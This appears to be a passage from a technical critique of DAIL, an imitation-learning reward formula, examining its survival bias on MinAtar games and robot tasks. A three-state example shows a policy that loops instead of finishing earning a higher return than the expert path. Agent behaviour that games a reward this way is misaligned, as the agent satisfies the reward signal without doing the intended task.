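- 0.5 · (tanh(x) + 1): 2.4%
- DAIL: 0.5%

An agent that survives without resembling the expert earns far less under DAIL than under the sigmoid or the positive reward, so it has to imitate the expert to earn much. Wang and Li's 2021 results for bounded formulas such as D² also support this.

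Filtering out noise and reducing the reward for merely surviving would both help on SpaceInvaders, so the factor test can't distinguish the two effects. Repeating the test with fixed-length episodes would distinguish them, because survival would then give no advantage.

### Could any of the test tasks reveal survival bias?

DAIL's reward is never negative, and the reward after an episode ends is zero, so it favours longer episodes. None of its test tasks could reveal harm from this bias. The robot tasks had episodes of fixed length. The three MinAtar games end when the player loses: in Breakout the ball gets past the paddle, in Asterix an enemy touches the player, and in SpaceInvaders an alien or its bullet reaches the player. The player should try to stay alive in all three games, and none of them ends because the player has finished a task.

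The choice of game may have influenced the formula. The researchers repeated the search once more on SpaceInvaders and once on Breakout, and list the top five formulas from each of the three searches. Thirteen of the fifteen can never be negative, and the other two fall no lower than about −0.03. By contrast, two of the four starting formulas fall without limit as D approaches zero. A search on games where ending early lowers the score would probably discard such formulas, but a search on a task with a goal to reach might keep different ones.

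The three-state example, in which a rival policy loops once before reaching the goal, suggests that looping would return more there than the expert's path. DAIL gives a reward of 0.25 for the move from state 1 to state 2, zero for the move back, and 0.533 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path returns 0.78 and the loop returns 1.01.

The expert's path would have the higher return only if the reward for its last move were above 12.4. DAIL's reward never exceeds 1, so no discriminator could make finishing the better choice, though this same upper limit may steady training on MinAtar.
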